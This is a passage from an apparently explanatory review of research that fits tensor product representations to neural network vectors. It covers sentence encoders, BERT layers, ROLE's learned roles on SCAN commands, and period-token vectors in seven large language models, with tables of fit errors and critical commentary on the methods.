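Tree roles have the lowest error for every encoder, but the margin is clear only for the two networks that process sentences bottom-up along a tree. It is largest for the sentiment model, where the error with tree roles is more than a third lower than with a bag of words. For InferSent, all the errors fall between 0.16 and 0.19.

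Differences of about 0.02 in this table probably mean nothing, because imperfect training can produce gaps that large. With perfect fitting, bidirectional roles could not do worse than left-to-right ones, but they did for Skip-thought (0.47 against 0.45) and for the sentiment model (0.26 against 0.24). For Skip-thought they also did worse than bag-of-words, which every scheme can reproduce.

### Classifiers that read the fitted vectors

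These encoders have no decoder that writes the sentence back out, so the researchers could not measure substitution accuracy. Instead, for each of four standard language tasks, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors, froze it, gave it the TPDN's vectors, and counted how often its answer stayed the same. The tasks were rating the sentiment of movie reviews, judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other, scoring how similar two sentences are, and natural language inference on SNLI.

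On the first three tasks, positions made hardly any difference. SPINN's average agreement was 0.74 with bag-of-words roles and between 0.73 and 0.76 with the other roles. The sentiment model's average was 0.81 with bag-of-words roles and 0.82 or 0.83 with the others. For InferSent, when the classifier labeled reviews as positive or negative, bag-of-words roles scored 0.84, in the middle of a range from 0.82 to 0.85.

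Some of this agreement is weak evidence of a good fit. On the paraphrase task, a classifier trained on the sentiment model's original vectors gave the same answer for the fitted vectors 98% or 99% of the time under every role scheme. But that classifier was right only 66% of the time, with an F1 score (which combines the share of true paraphrases it finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct) of 0.80. A classifier that calls every pair a paraphrase would get the same scores if 66% of the pairs were paraphrases, and its answers would be the same whatever vectors it received.

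Natural language inference was the exception. Chance agreement here is about 0.33.

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Right-to-left | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Bidirectional | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues call the gains from structured roles "rather modest". That is fair for InferSent, but for SPINN the gap between bag-of-words and tree roles is 18 points, and even left-to-right roles close most of it. The sentiment model's 0.67 with tree roles is harder to interpret because its original vectors supported only 42% accuracy on this task, so the TPDN was reproducing the answers of a classifier that barely beat chance.

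The sentences on which the researchers fitted the TPDNs also came from SNLI. The movie reviews were unfamiliar text, so errors on them could have hidden an advantage for structured roles.

In a variant in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained a new classifier on the TPDN's vectors instead of reusing the old one. SPINN's own vectors gave 79% accuracy on SNLI. With the old classifier, tree roles gave 69% and bag-of-words 54%. With a new classifier, they gave 73% and 71%. The old classifier therefore depended on something that the bag-of-words fit had lost, but a classifier trained on sums of word vectors could still solve most of the task.

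No scheme fitted Skip-thought. Agreement between the fitted and original versions was close to chance on SNLI, and their sentence similarity scores had a slightly negative correlation. The paper calls the reason unclear.

### Analogies that hold under some role schemes and not others

The third test needs no fitting. Like the identities for letter strings, it rests on which combinations of vectors cancel in a TPR. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues built sets of short sentences such that the predicted cancellation happens under some role schemes and fails under others. Their example is

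$$\textit{I see now} - \textit{I see} = \textit{you know now} - \textit{you know}$$

With left-to-right roles, counting from zero, the left side is

$$(\text{I}{:}0 + \text{see}{:}1 + \text{now}{:}2) - (\text{I}{:}0 + \text{see}{:}1) = \text{now}{:}2$$

and the right side also comes to now:2, so the analogy holds. With right-to-left roles, adding *now* at the end shifts every other word. The left side becomes

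$$(\text{I}{:}2 + \text{see}{:}1 + \text{now}{:}0) - (\text{I}{:}1 + \text{see}{:}0)$$

in which nothing cancels, because *I* and *see* have different roles in the two sentences. The right side has the same leftovers with *you* and *know* in place of *I* and *see*, so the two sides differ. With bag-of-words roles both sides reduce to the vector for *now*, and the analogy holds again.

Each analogy yields four equations, each with a different sentence alone on one side, such as *I see* = *I see now* − *you know now* + *you know*. The score is the distance between the two sides, computed with the encoder's own vectors, divided by the average distance between vectors in the set. An encoder that followed a scheme exactly would score 0 on the analogies for that scheme.

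| Analogies for | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Right-to-left | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Bidirectional | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Tree | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Every encoder does worst on the bag-of-words analogies, which is good evidence that none of them is a pure bag of words. Testing with sentences that differ only in controlled ways reveals some sensitivity to structure that the ordinary language tasks did not detect.

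Every encoder also does best on the bidirectional analogies, and McCoy, Linzen and colleagues interpret the scores of InferSent, Skip-thought and SPINN as most consistent with bidirectional roles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any analogy that holds under bidirectional roles, such as *I see now* − *I see then* = *you know now* − *you know then*, also holds under left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles, which only merge bidirectional roles. An encoder using any of the four schemes should therefore do best on these analogies.

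Skip-thought is again the odd case, with the lowest distance in the table (0.24) although no TPDN could fit it. Perhaps its vectors have a fairly regular arrangement, and the poor fits came from the fitting procedure.

### A bag of words plus something

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues conjecture that these vectors are a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information that is not always present. This would explain why bag-of-words roles fit well but not perfectly, and why the bag-of-words analogies fail. They leave two alternatives open.

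One possible explanation is that the encoders have a robust role scheme that nobody tried. None of the five schemes tested used grammatical labels such as subject and object, for example. The other is that the encoders represent structure in some way that is not a TPR. In a TPR, each word adds its own fixed contribution, given its role. But in *not good*, the word *not* changes what *good* contributes to the sentiment, and a TPR could not capture this unless its roles recorded the neighbouring word. Wickelroles do record it, but the researchers had dropped them for sentences.

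The researchers point to the training tasks to explain why the encoders would neglect structure. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues reached high accuracy on SNLI with a model that ignores word order, so an encoder trained on SNLI has little reason to keep the order, much like the network trained to sort digits. In their two-page summary from 2020, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues write more strongly that the encoders "show few signs of structure", which goes a little beyond what the analogies support.

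The explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison with digit networks, since the researchers did not train a sentence encoder on different tasks to see whether its vectors changed. It also can't fully explain the results. InferSent and SPINN learned from the same corpus, yet replacing the best structured roles with a bag of words lowers agreement on SNLI by 6 points for InferSent and 18 for SPINN. SPINN's use of a tree to read the sentence probably made some difference too.

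### BERT, layer by layer

BERT (2018) is a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides and to judge whether one sentence follows another. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) applied the TPDN to a 12-layer BERT. At each layer, they took the vector of the marker that starts every input, which collects information from the rest of the sentence by attention. They followed the same procedure as for the four encoders, using SNLI sentences and keeping BERT's own input word vectors fixed as the fillers.

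Their tree roles came from an automatic parser, and they added a useful control in which the roles came from random binary trees. These are the squared errors on SNLI test sentences, multiplied by 1,000, for six of the layers:

| Role scheme | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 42.8 | 30.5 |
| Right-to-left | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 20.3 | 48.6 | 33.9 |
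| Bidirectional | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 | 45.3 | 33.4 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| Random tree | 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 21.4 | 48.6 | 34.0 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 22.1 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

In the first four layers, right-to-left roles have the lowest error or tie for it. From layer 5 onwards, tree roles always have the lowest error, 5% to 15% below that of left-to-right roles, the next best, and 17% to 30% below that of bag-of-words. Random trees do much worse than real ones in these layers, so the advantage comes from the grammar and not from the tree shape alone. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT "implicitly implements a tree-based scheme".

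The errors support only the narrower claim that, among these six fitted models, the one with parse trees came closest to BERT's vectors in the upper two-thirds of the network. Jawahar and colleagues did not normalise the errors, so a value of 0.0363 at layer 10 could mean that the TPDN captures nearly all of the variation in the vectors or rather little of it. The rise in error from layer to layer doesn't resolve this. The opening marker is identical in every input, so its vector has probably absorbed little of the sentence after one layer, and almost any model could fit it.

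The bidirectional row is a bigger worry because bidirectional roles did worse than left-to-right roles at all 12 layers, and five times worse at layer 1. The fitting must have gone wrong for this scheme, perhaps because many of its roles occur too rarely in the data. At layer 10, a properly fitted bidirectional TPDN should have an error of 42.8 or less, but these results don't show whether it would beat the tree's 36.3.

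The BERT experiment also had no substitution test, so it leaves open whether anything downstream depends on the part of the vector that tree roles capture better. Tree roles gave the lowest squared error for InferSent too, but they tied with left-to-right and bidirectional roles when a classifier had to use the substituted vectors.

Other evidence in the same paper suggests that the vector is more than a bag of words. Jawahar and colleagues trained classifiers on it to detect disturbed word order. The classifiers' accuracy was 50.3% at layer 1, which is chance, and 87.0% at layer 9. This is evidence that the vector is sensitive to word order, but not that it encodes trees rather than positions.

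### What changed with larger models

Neither result carried over to modern language models. In 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found that bidirectional roles closely fit the end-of-sentence vectors of seven large language models, and clearly beat roles taken from grammar. Their test was also more demanding, because they trained a decoder to reproduce the whole sentence from the vector, which a fit that loses word order can't pass. The weak structure found in 2019 therefore seems to reflect those encoders, and perhaps tests that hardly needed word order, more than language-processing networks in general.

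The newer result doesn't strictly contradict the one for BERT. BERT reads in both directions, Jawahar and colleagues used the vector at the start of the input rather than the end, and their trees had no grammatical labels, whereas the 2026 roles were built from such labels.

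## Learning the roles instead of positing them: networks trained on SCAN commands

A TPDN can only test role schemes that researchers have already thought of, so a poor fit, like that of the digit-copying networks with bidirectional decoders, could mean that the network uses an untried scheme or no TPR at all. In 2019 Soulos and colleagues addressed this with the Role Learner (ROLE), a model that learns the role scheme along with the filler and role vectors. It receives the inputs and the target network's vectors but no role labels. They applied it to a recurrent network that turns commands into actions, and published the final version of the paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2020.

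### The SCAN task

SCAN is a set of 20,910 commands in a small artificial language. Lake and Baroni introduced it in 2018 to test whether networks can recombine familiar parts. The network reads a command and has to write out the actions, where TL and TR stand for a left and a right turn:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | TL JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left | TL TL JUMP |
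| jump around left | TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP |
| jump opposite left after walk around right | TR WALK TR WALK TR WALK TR WALK TL TL JUMP |

A simple command is an action word followed by optional modifiers in a fixed order, first *opposite* or *around*, then *left* or *right*, then *twice* or *thrice*. The grammar allows 102 simple commands. Every other command joins two simple ones with *and* or *after*, and *after* puts the second command's actions first. That makes 2 × 102² joined commands, so only about one SCAN command in 200 is simple.

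The target network was a GRU encoder and decoder with a 100-dimensional hidden state and no attention, so the decoder relied only on the encoder's last hidden state. The network got 98.47% of the test commands entirely right. These came from SCAN's simple split, which holds out commands at random, so most were new pairings of simple commands the network had already seen. The experiment did not use Lake and Baroni's harder tests, on which recurrent networks fail badly.

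### How ROLE assigns roles

ROLE replaces one part of the TPDN, the table that maps each role label to a role vector. It processes a command of *T* words as follows.

1. It looks up an adjustable filler vector *f*ₜ for each word.
2. An LSTM reads these vectors and produces a hidden state *q*ₜ at every word. The LSTM runs in both directions, so *q*ₜ can depend on the whole command.
3. A linear layer turns *q*ₜ into one score for each available role, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With *k*_ρ for the layer's weights for role ρ, the weight of that role at word *t* is

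$$a_{t\rho} = \frac{\exp(k_\rho \cdot q_t)}{\sum_\sigma \exp(k_\sigma \cdot q_t)}$$

4. The word's role vector is the weighted sum of the vectors *v*_ρ in an adjustable dictionary of roles:

$$r_t = \sum_\rho a_{t\rho}\, v_\rho$$

5. From here on it is an ordinary TPDN, with a linear map *M* and a constant *b*:

$$\hat{E} = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t \otimes r_t\Big) + b$$

Training adjusts all of these parts together to minimise, over all the commands,

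$$\| \hat{E} - E \|^2 + \lambda\,(R_1 + R_2 + R_3)$$

The first term is the TPDN's squared error. The other three are regularisers, penalties that steer the fit towards certain solutions, and λ sets their strength. For SCAN, ROLE could use up to 50 roles, each with a vector of length 50, and λ was 0.02, the best of three values tried.

### Pushing each word towards one role

Without the penalties, a word could have 30% of one role and 70% of another. In a symbolic structure it has a single role, so its weights should be 1 for that role and 0 for the rest. The first two penalties favour such weights:

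$$R_1 = \sum_{t}\sum_{\rho} a_{t\rho}(1 - a_{t\rho}) \qquad\qquad R_2 = -\sum_{t}\sum_{\rho} a_{t\rho}^2$$

A word with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) adds 0.5 to *R*₁, one with (0.9, 0.1, 0) adds 0.18, and one with (1, 0, 0) adds nothing. *R*₂ is also lowest for weights like (1, 0, 0), because nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum have the largest sum of squares when all but one are zero.

Soulos and colleagues write that using both terms helped in practice. But since the weights of each word add up to 1, *R*₁ equals *T* + *R*₂, where *T* is the length of the command. The two penalties therefore have the same gradient, so using both is the same as doubling one of them, and any benefit must have come from the stronger penalty.

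The third penalty discourages two words from sharing a role. It adds up the weight that each role receives over the whole command:

$$R_3 = \sum_\rho \big(s_\rho(1 - s_\rho)\big)^2, \qquad s_\rho = \sum_t a_{t\rho}$$

A role has no penalty if its total is 0 or 1. If all four words of a command have the same role, that role's total is 4 and its penalty is (4 × (1 − 4))² = 144. So ROLE has a strong bias against bag-of-words solutions, which matters for the sentence encoders below.

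These penalties affect only ROLE. The GRU had finished training on an ordinary task loss before the fitting began, and its recorded vectors stay fixed. If those vectors are not close to a sum of word-role products, no setting of λ can change that, and ROLE will end up with a large error or blended roles. When several role schemes fit about equally well, however, the penalties can influence which one ROLE finds. Soulos and colleagues also warn that training can get stuck in a poor solution, so results may vary from run to run.

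### A check on networks with known roles

The 2019 preprint first tests ROLE on two networks trained to copy digits. Their roles are known because their encoders are TPDNs, one with left-to-right roles and the other with tree roles. The test is whether ROLE can recover those roles from the encoders' vectors.

The V-measure scores how well ROLE recovered the roles. It compares ROLE's grouping of the digits by role with the true grouping and equals 1 when the two match. On the left-to-right network, ROLE reached a substitution accuracy of 100% and a V-measure of 1. On the tree network, its substitution accuracy was 98.61%, almost the same as the network's own accuracy of 98.62%, but its V-measure was only 0.815.

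In the tree experiment, ROLE reproduced the network's behaviour almost perfectly with roles that only partly matched the ones built into the network. High substitution accuracy on a network whose true roles are unknown therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned roles are the ones the network uses.

### Scores on SCAN

Soulos and colleagues evaluated the learned roles in three ways. The continuous version keeps the blended role vectors from training. The snapped version gives each word only its highest-weighted role, without further training. The discrete version is an ordinary TPDN trained from scratch with those single roles as labels. The table gives substitution accuracies, averaged over three random starting points, for these three versions and for TPDNs that use the six posited schemes.

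| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | 94.83% |
| Learned, discrete | 92.44% |
| Learned, snapped | 81.71% |
| Wickelroles | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
| Tree | 4.31% |

The standard deviation was below one percentage point everywhere except in the snapped version, where it was 7.28.

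The continuous score is the highest but the weakest evidence of additive structure. The LSTM reads the entire command before ROLE assigns any role, and a blend of 50 roles can take infinitely many values, so one word's role vector could carry information about all the other words. The discrete version mostly prevents this. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and SCAN has 13 words, so the discrete TPDN has at most 208 word-role vectors to represent 20,910 commands. Its score of 92.44% is still strong evidence that the GRU's vectors have an additive structure.

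The structure of the commands helps explain the positional schemes' poor scores. The word *twice* has the same function in *jump twice after walk* and *jump opposite left twice after walk*, but it is the second word in one and the fourth in the other. A scheme that counts from the ends of the whole command therefore assigns it different positions. Wickelroles probably do better because a word's neighbours often indicate its position in its half of the command.

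The experiment doesn't establish Soulos and colleagues' stronger claim that "no human-generated role scheme" would approximate the learned one well. An analyst who knew the grammar of SCAN might try roles such as "action word of the command that comes out first". Only the tree scheme in the table could have reflected the grammar, and the paper doesn't specify what trees it used for SCAN.

### The rule behind the learned roles

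ROLE returns a number for each word, such as 11 or 46, without any indication of what it means. Soulos and colleagues went through the assignments on the training commands and wrote down by hand a rule that predicts them. The rule first asks whether the command contains *and*, *after* or neither, then looks mostly at a word's place within its half of the command. These are the main entries for commands with *after*:

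| Word | Role |
|---|---|
| Before *after*: last word | 8 |
| Before *after*: second-to-last word | 36 |
| Before *after*: first word, if not one of the last two | 11 |
| After *after*: last word | 46 |
| After *after*: second-to-last word | 4 |
| After *after*: first word, if that half has *thrice* and *opposite* or *around* | 10 |
| After *after*: second word, if that half ends with *thrice* | 17 |
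| *after* itself | 17 if no other word has it, otherwise usually 43 |

For *jump around left after walk thrice*, the rule predicts the roles that ROLE assigned: *jump* 11, *around* 36, *left* 8, *after* 17, *walk* 4 and *thrice* 46. It predicts every role correctly for 98.7% of all commands (20,642 of 20,910), and does equally well on training and test commands.

Some of the roles make sense given the task. Role 30 belongs only to the word *and*, and role 17 occurs in every command with *after* and in no others. Together they encode whether the decoder should produce one simple command or two, and in which order. The last word of each half has its own role, probably because that is where *twice* or *thrice* appears if there is one. In a talk, Soulos and colleagues compare this to a programming assignment in which one student writes code that parses the command into a data structure and another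 writes code that produces the actions from it. They caution that the decoder may not work in these steps, since they analyzed the vector and not the decoder's computation.

The complete rule has 47 conditions. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that each is simple to state but that the rule as a whole is not transparent. It assigns role 46, for instance, to the last word after *after*, to the first word before *and* (if that half has more than one word), and to the action word of a simple command without *twice* or *thrice*, and no single meaning covers all three cases.

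They still consider the result good, because a rule that treated each word in each command separately could need as many as 151,688 conditions. They also estimate that describing what each of the 100 hidden units responds to would take about 200 lines, based on a guess of two lines per unit, and they call this comparison crude.

They also hypothesise that systematic generalisation requires a simpler role scheme, so the untidy roles may explain why such networks fail on SCAN's harder tests. This is plausible but untested, because they analysed no network that passes those tests.

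### Editing one word inside the vector

Substitution accuracy shows that the decoder can work with the whole approximated vector, but not that each word-role pair has its own effect. The difference matters because Jerry Fodor and his co-authors, who began criticizing neural network models of the mind in 1988, insisted that the parts of a representation can explain compositional behaviour only if each part has causal effects.

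Constituent surgery tests this directly. Take the command *run left twice after jump opposite right thrice*. By the rule, its roles are

$$\text{run}{:}11\quad \text{left}{:}36\quad \text{twice}{:}8\quad \text{after}{:}43\quad \text{jump}{:}10\quad \text{opposite}{:}17\quad \text{right}{:}4\quad \text{thrice}{:}46$$

The GRU encoder turns the command into a vector *E*, and the decoder produces TR TR JUMP three times and then TL RUN twice. To change *run* into *look*, subtract the fitted vector for *run* in role 11 and add the one for *look* in role 11:

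$$E' = E - M\,\mathrm{flatten}(f_{\text{run}} \otimes r_{11}) + M\,\mathrm{flatten}(f_{\text{look}} \otimes r_{11})$$

The edit does not involve the constant *b* because it only replaces one product with another. It starts from the GRU's actual vector rather than the approximation, so whatever the TPR failed to capture about the original command remains in the vector.

If the pair *run*:11 does what the analysis claims, the decoder should now treat *E*′ as the encoding of *look left twice after jump opposite right thrice*. It should keep the first nine actions and replace both RUNs with LOOK, and that is what it did. Soulos and colleagues then made four more edits to the same vector, each on top of the previous ones:

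| Edit | Role | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | | (TR TR JUMP) × 3, (TL RUN) × 2 |
| *run* → *look* | 11 | (TR TR JUMP) × 3, (TL LOOK) × 2 |
| *jump* → *walk* | 10 | (TR TR WALK) × 3, (TL LOOK) × 2 |
| *left* → *right* | 36 | (TR TR WALK) × 3, (TR LOOK) × 2 |
| *twice* → *thrice* | 8 | (TR TR WALK) × 3, (TR LOOK) × 3 |
| *opposite* → *around* | 17 | (TR WALK) × 12, (TR LOOK) × 3 |

Every output is correct. The last edit is the most convincing because exchanging one pair doubles the output from 15 actions to 30 and rearranges most of it. A decoder that only copied words from the vector could not do this.

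Replacing one word can change several filler-role pairs. Suppose the second half of an *after* command is *jump opposite right twice*. The full rule gives *jump* role 17 and *opposite* role 10. If *twice* becomes *thrice*, these two words swap roles, so the edit has to subtract three pairs and add three others. Soulos and colleagues updated the roles when this happened, but they never exchanged *and* for *after*, which would change roles throughout the command. With left-to-right roles, replacing a word always changes exactly one pair. The learned roles are less cleanly separate from the fillers because a word's role can depend on which other words are present.

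To measure accuracy, the researchers applied random sequences of edits, each replacing a word with another of the same grammatical category. In a shorter version of the paper from NeurIPS 2019, Soulos and colleagues report that the decoder was right 98.5% of the time with no edits, which is the network's own accuracy, and more than 83% of the time for any number of edits. That version also includes a less successful edit. After *opposite* becomes *around*, one of the turns in the output goes the wrong way and the final LOOK is missing, though this might be a misprint.

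The edits used roles from the handwritten rule, so their success supports the rule as well as the TPR. But each edited vector represents another valid SCAN command, most likely one from the GRU's training set, so the edits don't show that the network could handle a new combination. In 2026 McCoy, Soulos and colleagues made similar edits in a large language model, for example moving *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer in *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*.

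### The sentence encoders again

Learned roles could be used to test whether the four sentence encoders used a scheme that nobody had posited. Soulos and colleagues fitted ROLE, again with 50 roles, to the encoders' vectors for SNLI sentences. The squared errors they report differ in scale between encoders, so the table divides each error by that of the bag-of-words TPDN for the same encoder. Values below 1 mean a closer fit than the bag-of-words TPDN.

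| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Learned, discrete | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Left-to-right | 1.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Right-to-left | 2.24 | 20.07 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Bidirectional | 2.11 | 4.45 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Tree | 1.79 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

The continuous roles have the lowest error for every encoder except Skip-thought, where a bag of words is best. The discrete version beats all the posited schemes only on SPINN. The snapped version, which the table omits, beats them on SPINN and, by about 4%, on InferSent. Soulos and colleagues conclude that the results, "although not definitive", provide no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders.

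These results don't justify much confidence either way. Every posited scheme can reproduce a bag of words, so a well-fitted TPDN should never score above 1. Many of them do, and right-to-left roles on Skip-thought are twenty times worse than a bag of words. Left-to-right roles on InferSent do almost twice as badly as a bag of words here, but McCoy, Linzen and colleagues found in the 2019 TPDN paper that they did slightly better. Poor training of the posited schemes probably makes ROLE look better by comparison. But the third penalty discourages ROLE from giving many words the same role, so ROLE may do worse than it should on an encoder that mostly adds up its words.

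The clearest gains are on the sentiment model and SPINN, the two encoders that process sentences up a tree. Tree roles had also helped these two most in the earlier experiments. Soulos and colleagues discount SPINN's gain because its error is within the same order of magnitude as that of a bag of words, but that is a loose standard for judging a 21% reduction. They didn't run classifiers on the fitted vectors, so it isn't known whether the gain would change any answers.

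### What is left to the analyst

ROLE learns the roles, but the analyst still chooses the fillers. In SCAN each word is an obvious filler, but in other data it may be unclear whether a filler should be a word, part of a word or a phrase. The analyst also chooses the form of the model (a sum of products), the number of roles and the strength of the penalties.

Interpreting the roles that ROLE learned took more work than fitting the model, because somebody had to read thousands of role assignments and find the pattern. Anyone can check the resulting rule by counting how often it predicts the roles correctly, which is an advantage over naming features by eye. The check also exposes gaps in the rule. The published list has no entry for *twice* or *thrice* after a direction word in a simple command, as in *turn left twice*, but this affects only 60 of the 20,910 commands.

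A correct rule describes the roles ROLE assigned, but other assignments may also fit. ROLE had already matched the behaviour of the tree-role network with partly wrong roles. For SCAN, the researchers averaged substitution accuracy over three runs but didn't report whether the runs grouped the words in the same way. If the groupings matched, the rule would be much more likely to describe the GRU itself. Otherwise, some of the rule's oddities, such as the trading of roles 10 and 17, might come from one particular fit.

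Working out a rule for the learned roles by hand may also not scale. SCAN has only 13 words, and its grammar fixes the order of words within each half of a command, yet the rule still needed 47 conditions. A vocabulary of thousands of words and a real grammar could easily produce a role scheme that fits well but that nobody can describe. Soulos and colleagues excluded Transformers for a different reason, which is that ROLE needs one vector per input and a Transformer usually spreads a sentence over many. When McCoy, Soulos and colleagues studied large language models in 2026, they posited the roles instead of learning them.

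## End-of-sentence vectors in seven large language models

Before McCoy, Soulos and colleagues could posit roles for a large language model, they had to choose which of its vectors to analyse. A large language model is a Transformer trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Every layer produces one vector for each token. The text *Dogs jump.* has three tokens, so a model with 24 layers produces 72 vectors for it, none of which is designed to represent the whole sentence. With small Transformers, the researchers had solved this problem by building a bottleneck into the network, but they couldn't do that with a language model that was already trained. They had to guess which vector might represent a whole sentence and then check the guess.

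### Why they chose the period

These models work from left to right, so the vector for a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *The spy helped the poet.*, the vector for *spy* cannot contain information about *poet*. The period is a natural place to look for a representation of the whole sentence because every word comes before it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues also think a model would plausibly benefit from collecting information about a sentence in one place, since some situations call for information about all of it.

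Earlier experiments gave similar evidence. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens that look unimportant, such as articles and punctuation marks, carry a surprising amount of context. Removing them made models worse at MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over longer texts, even when the removed tokens were irrelevant. Other researchers had found that the vectors of punctuation marks encode whether a statement is true and whether its tone is positive.

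The evidence is less uniform than this suggests. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on punctuation tokens to test whether they are necessary and sufficient for model performance. In GPT-2, they were both at several layers. This was far less true of DeepSeek and not true at all of Gemma. The seven models below include GPT-2 and Gemma models, so in some of them the period's vector may encode the sentence even if the model makes little use of it.

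### Seven models and three kinds of text

The researchers needed models with public parameters. They picked several prominent families and, from the most recent release of each, chose the largest version that ran on a single A100 graphics processor. In each model they analysed the period's vector at five depths, from the first layer to the last.

| Model | Layers analysed | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
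| Gemma-3-27b | 1, 16, 31, 46, 62 | 5,376 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1, 12, 24, 36, 48 | 1,600 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 1, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 2,880 |
| Pythia-12b | 1, 9, 18, 27, 36 | 5,120 |
| Qwen3-14b | 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 5,120 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 5,120 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 1, 8, 16, 24, 32 | 4,096 |

The simplest texts were lists of three to five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300, such as *Here is a list of words: lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber.* The next texts were sentences like *The spy helped the poet.* Their subjects and objects came from a set of 80 occupations, and their verbs from a set of 16. The researchers used all 102,400 possible sentences (80 × 80 × 16) and kept a tenth for testing.

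The complex sentences came from a small grammar with six basic patterns. Some join two clauses with *and*, some embed one clause after a verb like *said*, some are passive, and some begin or end with a clause introduced by *when*, *after* or *before*. Adjectives and relative clauses are optional in several places. A typical sentence is *The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer.* This variety is needed because the subject of the simple sentences is always the second word, so experiments on those alone could not distinguish grammatical role from position.

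### Checking that the period holds the sentence

Language models, like the sentence encoders of 2019, have no decoder that reconstructs a sentence from a single vector, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues built one. For each combination of model, layer and kind of text, they trained five copies of a six-layer Transformer, the unpacking model, to reproduce the text before a period from the period's vector. Each copy was trained on 100,000 lists, 81,920 simple sentences or 200,000 complex sentences, depending on the kind of text.

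They first rescaled each entry of the vectors to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Vectors in language models often contain a few entries so large that they dominate measures of distance, although they matter little to the model's behaviour. Without the rescaling, a TPDN trained on squared error might mainly learn to fit those entries. The rescaling loses no information, since a linear layer can undo it.

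The unpacking models reproduced every simple sentence at all layers of all seven language models. They typically reproduced more than 85% of lists and more than 50% of complex sentences. One wrong word again made the whole answer wrong, so the figure for complex sentences understates how many words they got right.

A decoder's ability to recover the text is less surprising than it was a few years ago. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that Transformer language models map different inputs to different vectors, and found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the main theorems concern the final vector at the last token and treat a model's parameters as real numbers, although computers store them with limited precision.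 If the last token is a period, its final vector therefore determines the whole text, at least in the idealised case. A model cut off at its middle layer is a smaller Transformer of the same kind, so the argument probably extends to earlier layers.

The theorem doesn't make the text easy to recover. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses the last-layer vectors of all the tokens rather than just the final one, attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently. The unpacking models therefore add to the proof by showing that a decoder of modest size can learn to recover the sentence from one vector. But Nikolaou and colleagues also show that the property already holds when a network has random parameters. Training unpacking models and TPDNs on the period vectors of an untrained Transformer would be a useful control for how much of the result depends on learning.

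### The fits

The researchers then fitted TPDNs to the period vectors and fed the fitted vectors to the unpacking models, which were trained separately from the TPDNs. For lists, the fillers were the nouns, and the researchers compared bag-of-words roles, bidirectional roles and predecessor roles, in which a noun's role is the noun before it. In *lion, trouble, kindness*, the predecessor role of *trouble* is *lion*. Because no noun occurs twice in a list, pairing each noun with its predecessor is enough to reconstruct the order.

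The unpacking models did about as well on vectors fitted with bidirectional roles as on the real ones. They did substantially worse with predecessor roles, although there are 301 of those and only 12 bidirectional roles. With a bag of words, an unpacking model has to guess among 6 possible orders for three nouns and 120 for five.

With 300 nouns and 12 roles, the bidirectional TPDN has 3,600 word-role vectors, while the vocabulary allows more than two trillion lists. The fit is therefore good evidence that each noun in a given position makes a roughly fixed contribution to the period's vector. As with the letter lists, the fit doesn't rule out an unrelated vector for every noun-position pair, because the TPDN's filler vectors (300 entries) and role vectors (100 entries) were large enough to allow this.

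The researchers didn't fit left-to-right or right-to-left roles to the lists, so it is unknown whether the period's vector encodes both distances.

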